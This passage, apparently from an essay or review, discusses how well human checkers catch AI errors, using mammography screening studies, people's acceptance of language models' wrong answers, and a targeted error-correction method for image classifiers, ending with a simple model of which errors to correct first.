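The check removed far more false alarms than it added, but it raised the total number of cancers found by only seven, because the second readers dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. They found 96% of the cancers that the first reader had marked and 38% of those it hadn't. The cancers the first reader missed were presumably harder to see, but an unmarked mammogram may also have made the second reader less suspicious. Routine screening usually avoids that influence by having two radiologists read each mammogram independently before they compare results.

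κ calculated from independent answers can therefore overstate what a check will catch. If a person would have got an item right alone but accepts AI's wrong answer after seeing it, an unshared error becomes a shared one. Zhou and colleagues' participants often accepted language models' wrong answers in this way.

Radiologists, however, were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from AI rather than a person, mainly when it was a false alarm. Telling them whether AI or a person had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 14% to 19% and improved their final decisions. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because AI had made many more false alarms and the extra scrutiny didn't make up for them.

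The kind of error also mattered: radiologists removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. A large calcium deposit is a familiar harmless finding that a radiologist can dismiss quickly, while a harmless mass can look much more like cancer. The same system made both kinds of error, so the fact that a machine made a mistake doesn't by itself determine how easy it is to spot.

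People checking an AI's answers can catch only the errors they wouldn't make themselves, which favours a system that fails differently from people. But people tend to focus on the cases they find hard, and many of the errors that only the model makes will be on items that seem easy. A checker who reviews every answer carefully may catch these errors, but one who checks only the difficult-looking cases will probably catch few of them, and could be safer with a model whose errors are more human-like.

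### Correcting the least human mistakes first

Another approach is to remove the strangest mistakes before anyone sees them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, call it a human-like error to confuse two breeds of dog and a non-human error to confuse a dog with a cat. They argue that non-human errors do more damage to safety and trust. Their method adds two small classifiers to an existing image model:

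1. The image model gives a probability for every class, such as each breed of cat and dog.
2. The first classifier uses these probabilities to predict whether the model's answer is wrong.
3. If so, the second predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human.
4. The system leaves a human-like error alone. For a non-human one, it switches to the most probable class in the other group, for example from a breed of cat to a breed of dog.

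The method reduced non-human errors by 8% on photographs of pets, 13% on images of prostate tissue and 34% on images of skin lesions. In the medical tests, a non-human error meant confusing a benign case with a malignant one.

| Skin lesions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant, labelled benign | 67 | 70 |

The improvement on skin lesions came entirely from fewer false alarms, and missed cancers rose slightly. On prostate tissue, however, the method reduced the number of malignant samples labelled benign from 136 to 115.

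Nobody compared these errors with people's. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates define "non-human" errors by category and acknowledge that people may make some of the same mistakes on skin lesions. Their method therefore targets errors between important categories, which may be a sensible goal, rather than errors that people don't make.

If a person will check the output, it may not be best to correct unshared errors first. The checker will miss the errors she shares with the model, so correcting one of those always removes an error from the final result. Correcting an unshared error makes no difference if she would have caught it anyway. Suppose she catches a share c of the unshared errors, and each of those does v times as much harm as a shared one. If both kinds are equally easy to fix, correcting unshared errors first is better only when

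v(1 − c) > 1.

If she catches 80% of them, they have to be more than five times as harmful to come first, but if they are so unfamiliar that she catches only 20%, just over 1.25 times is enough.
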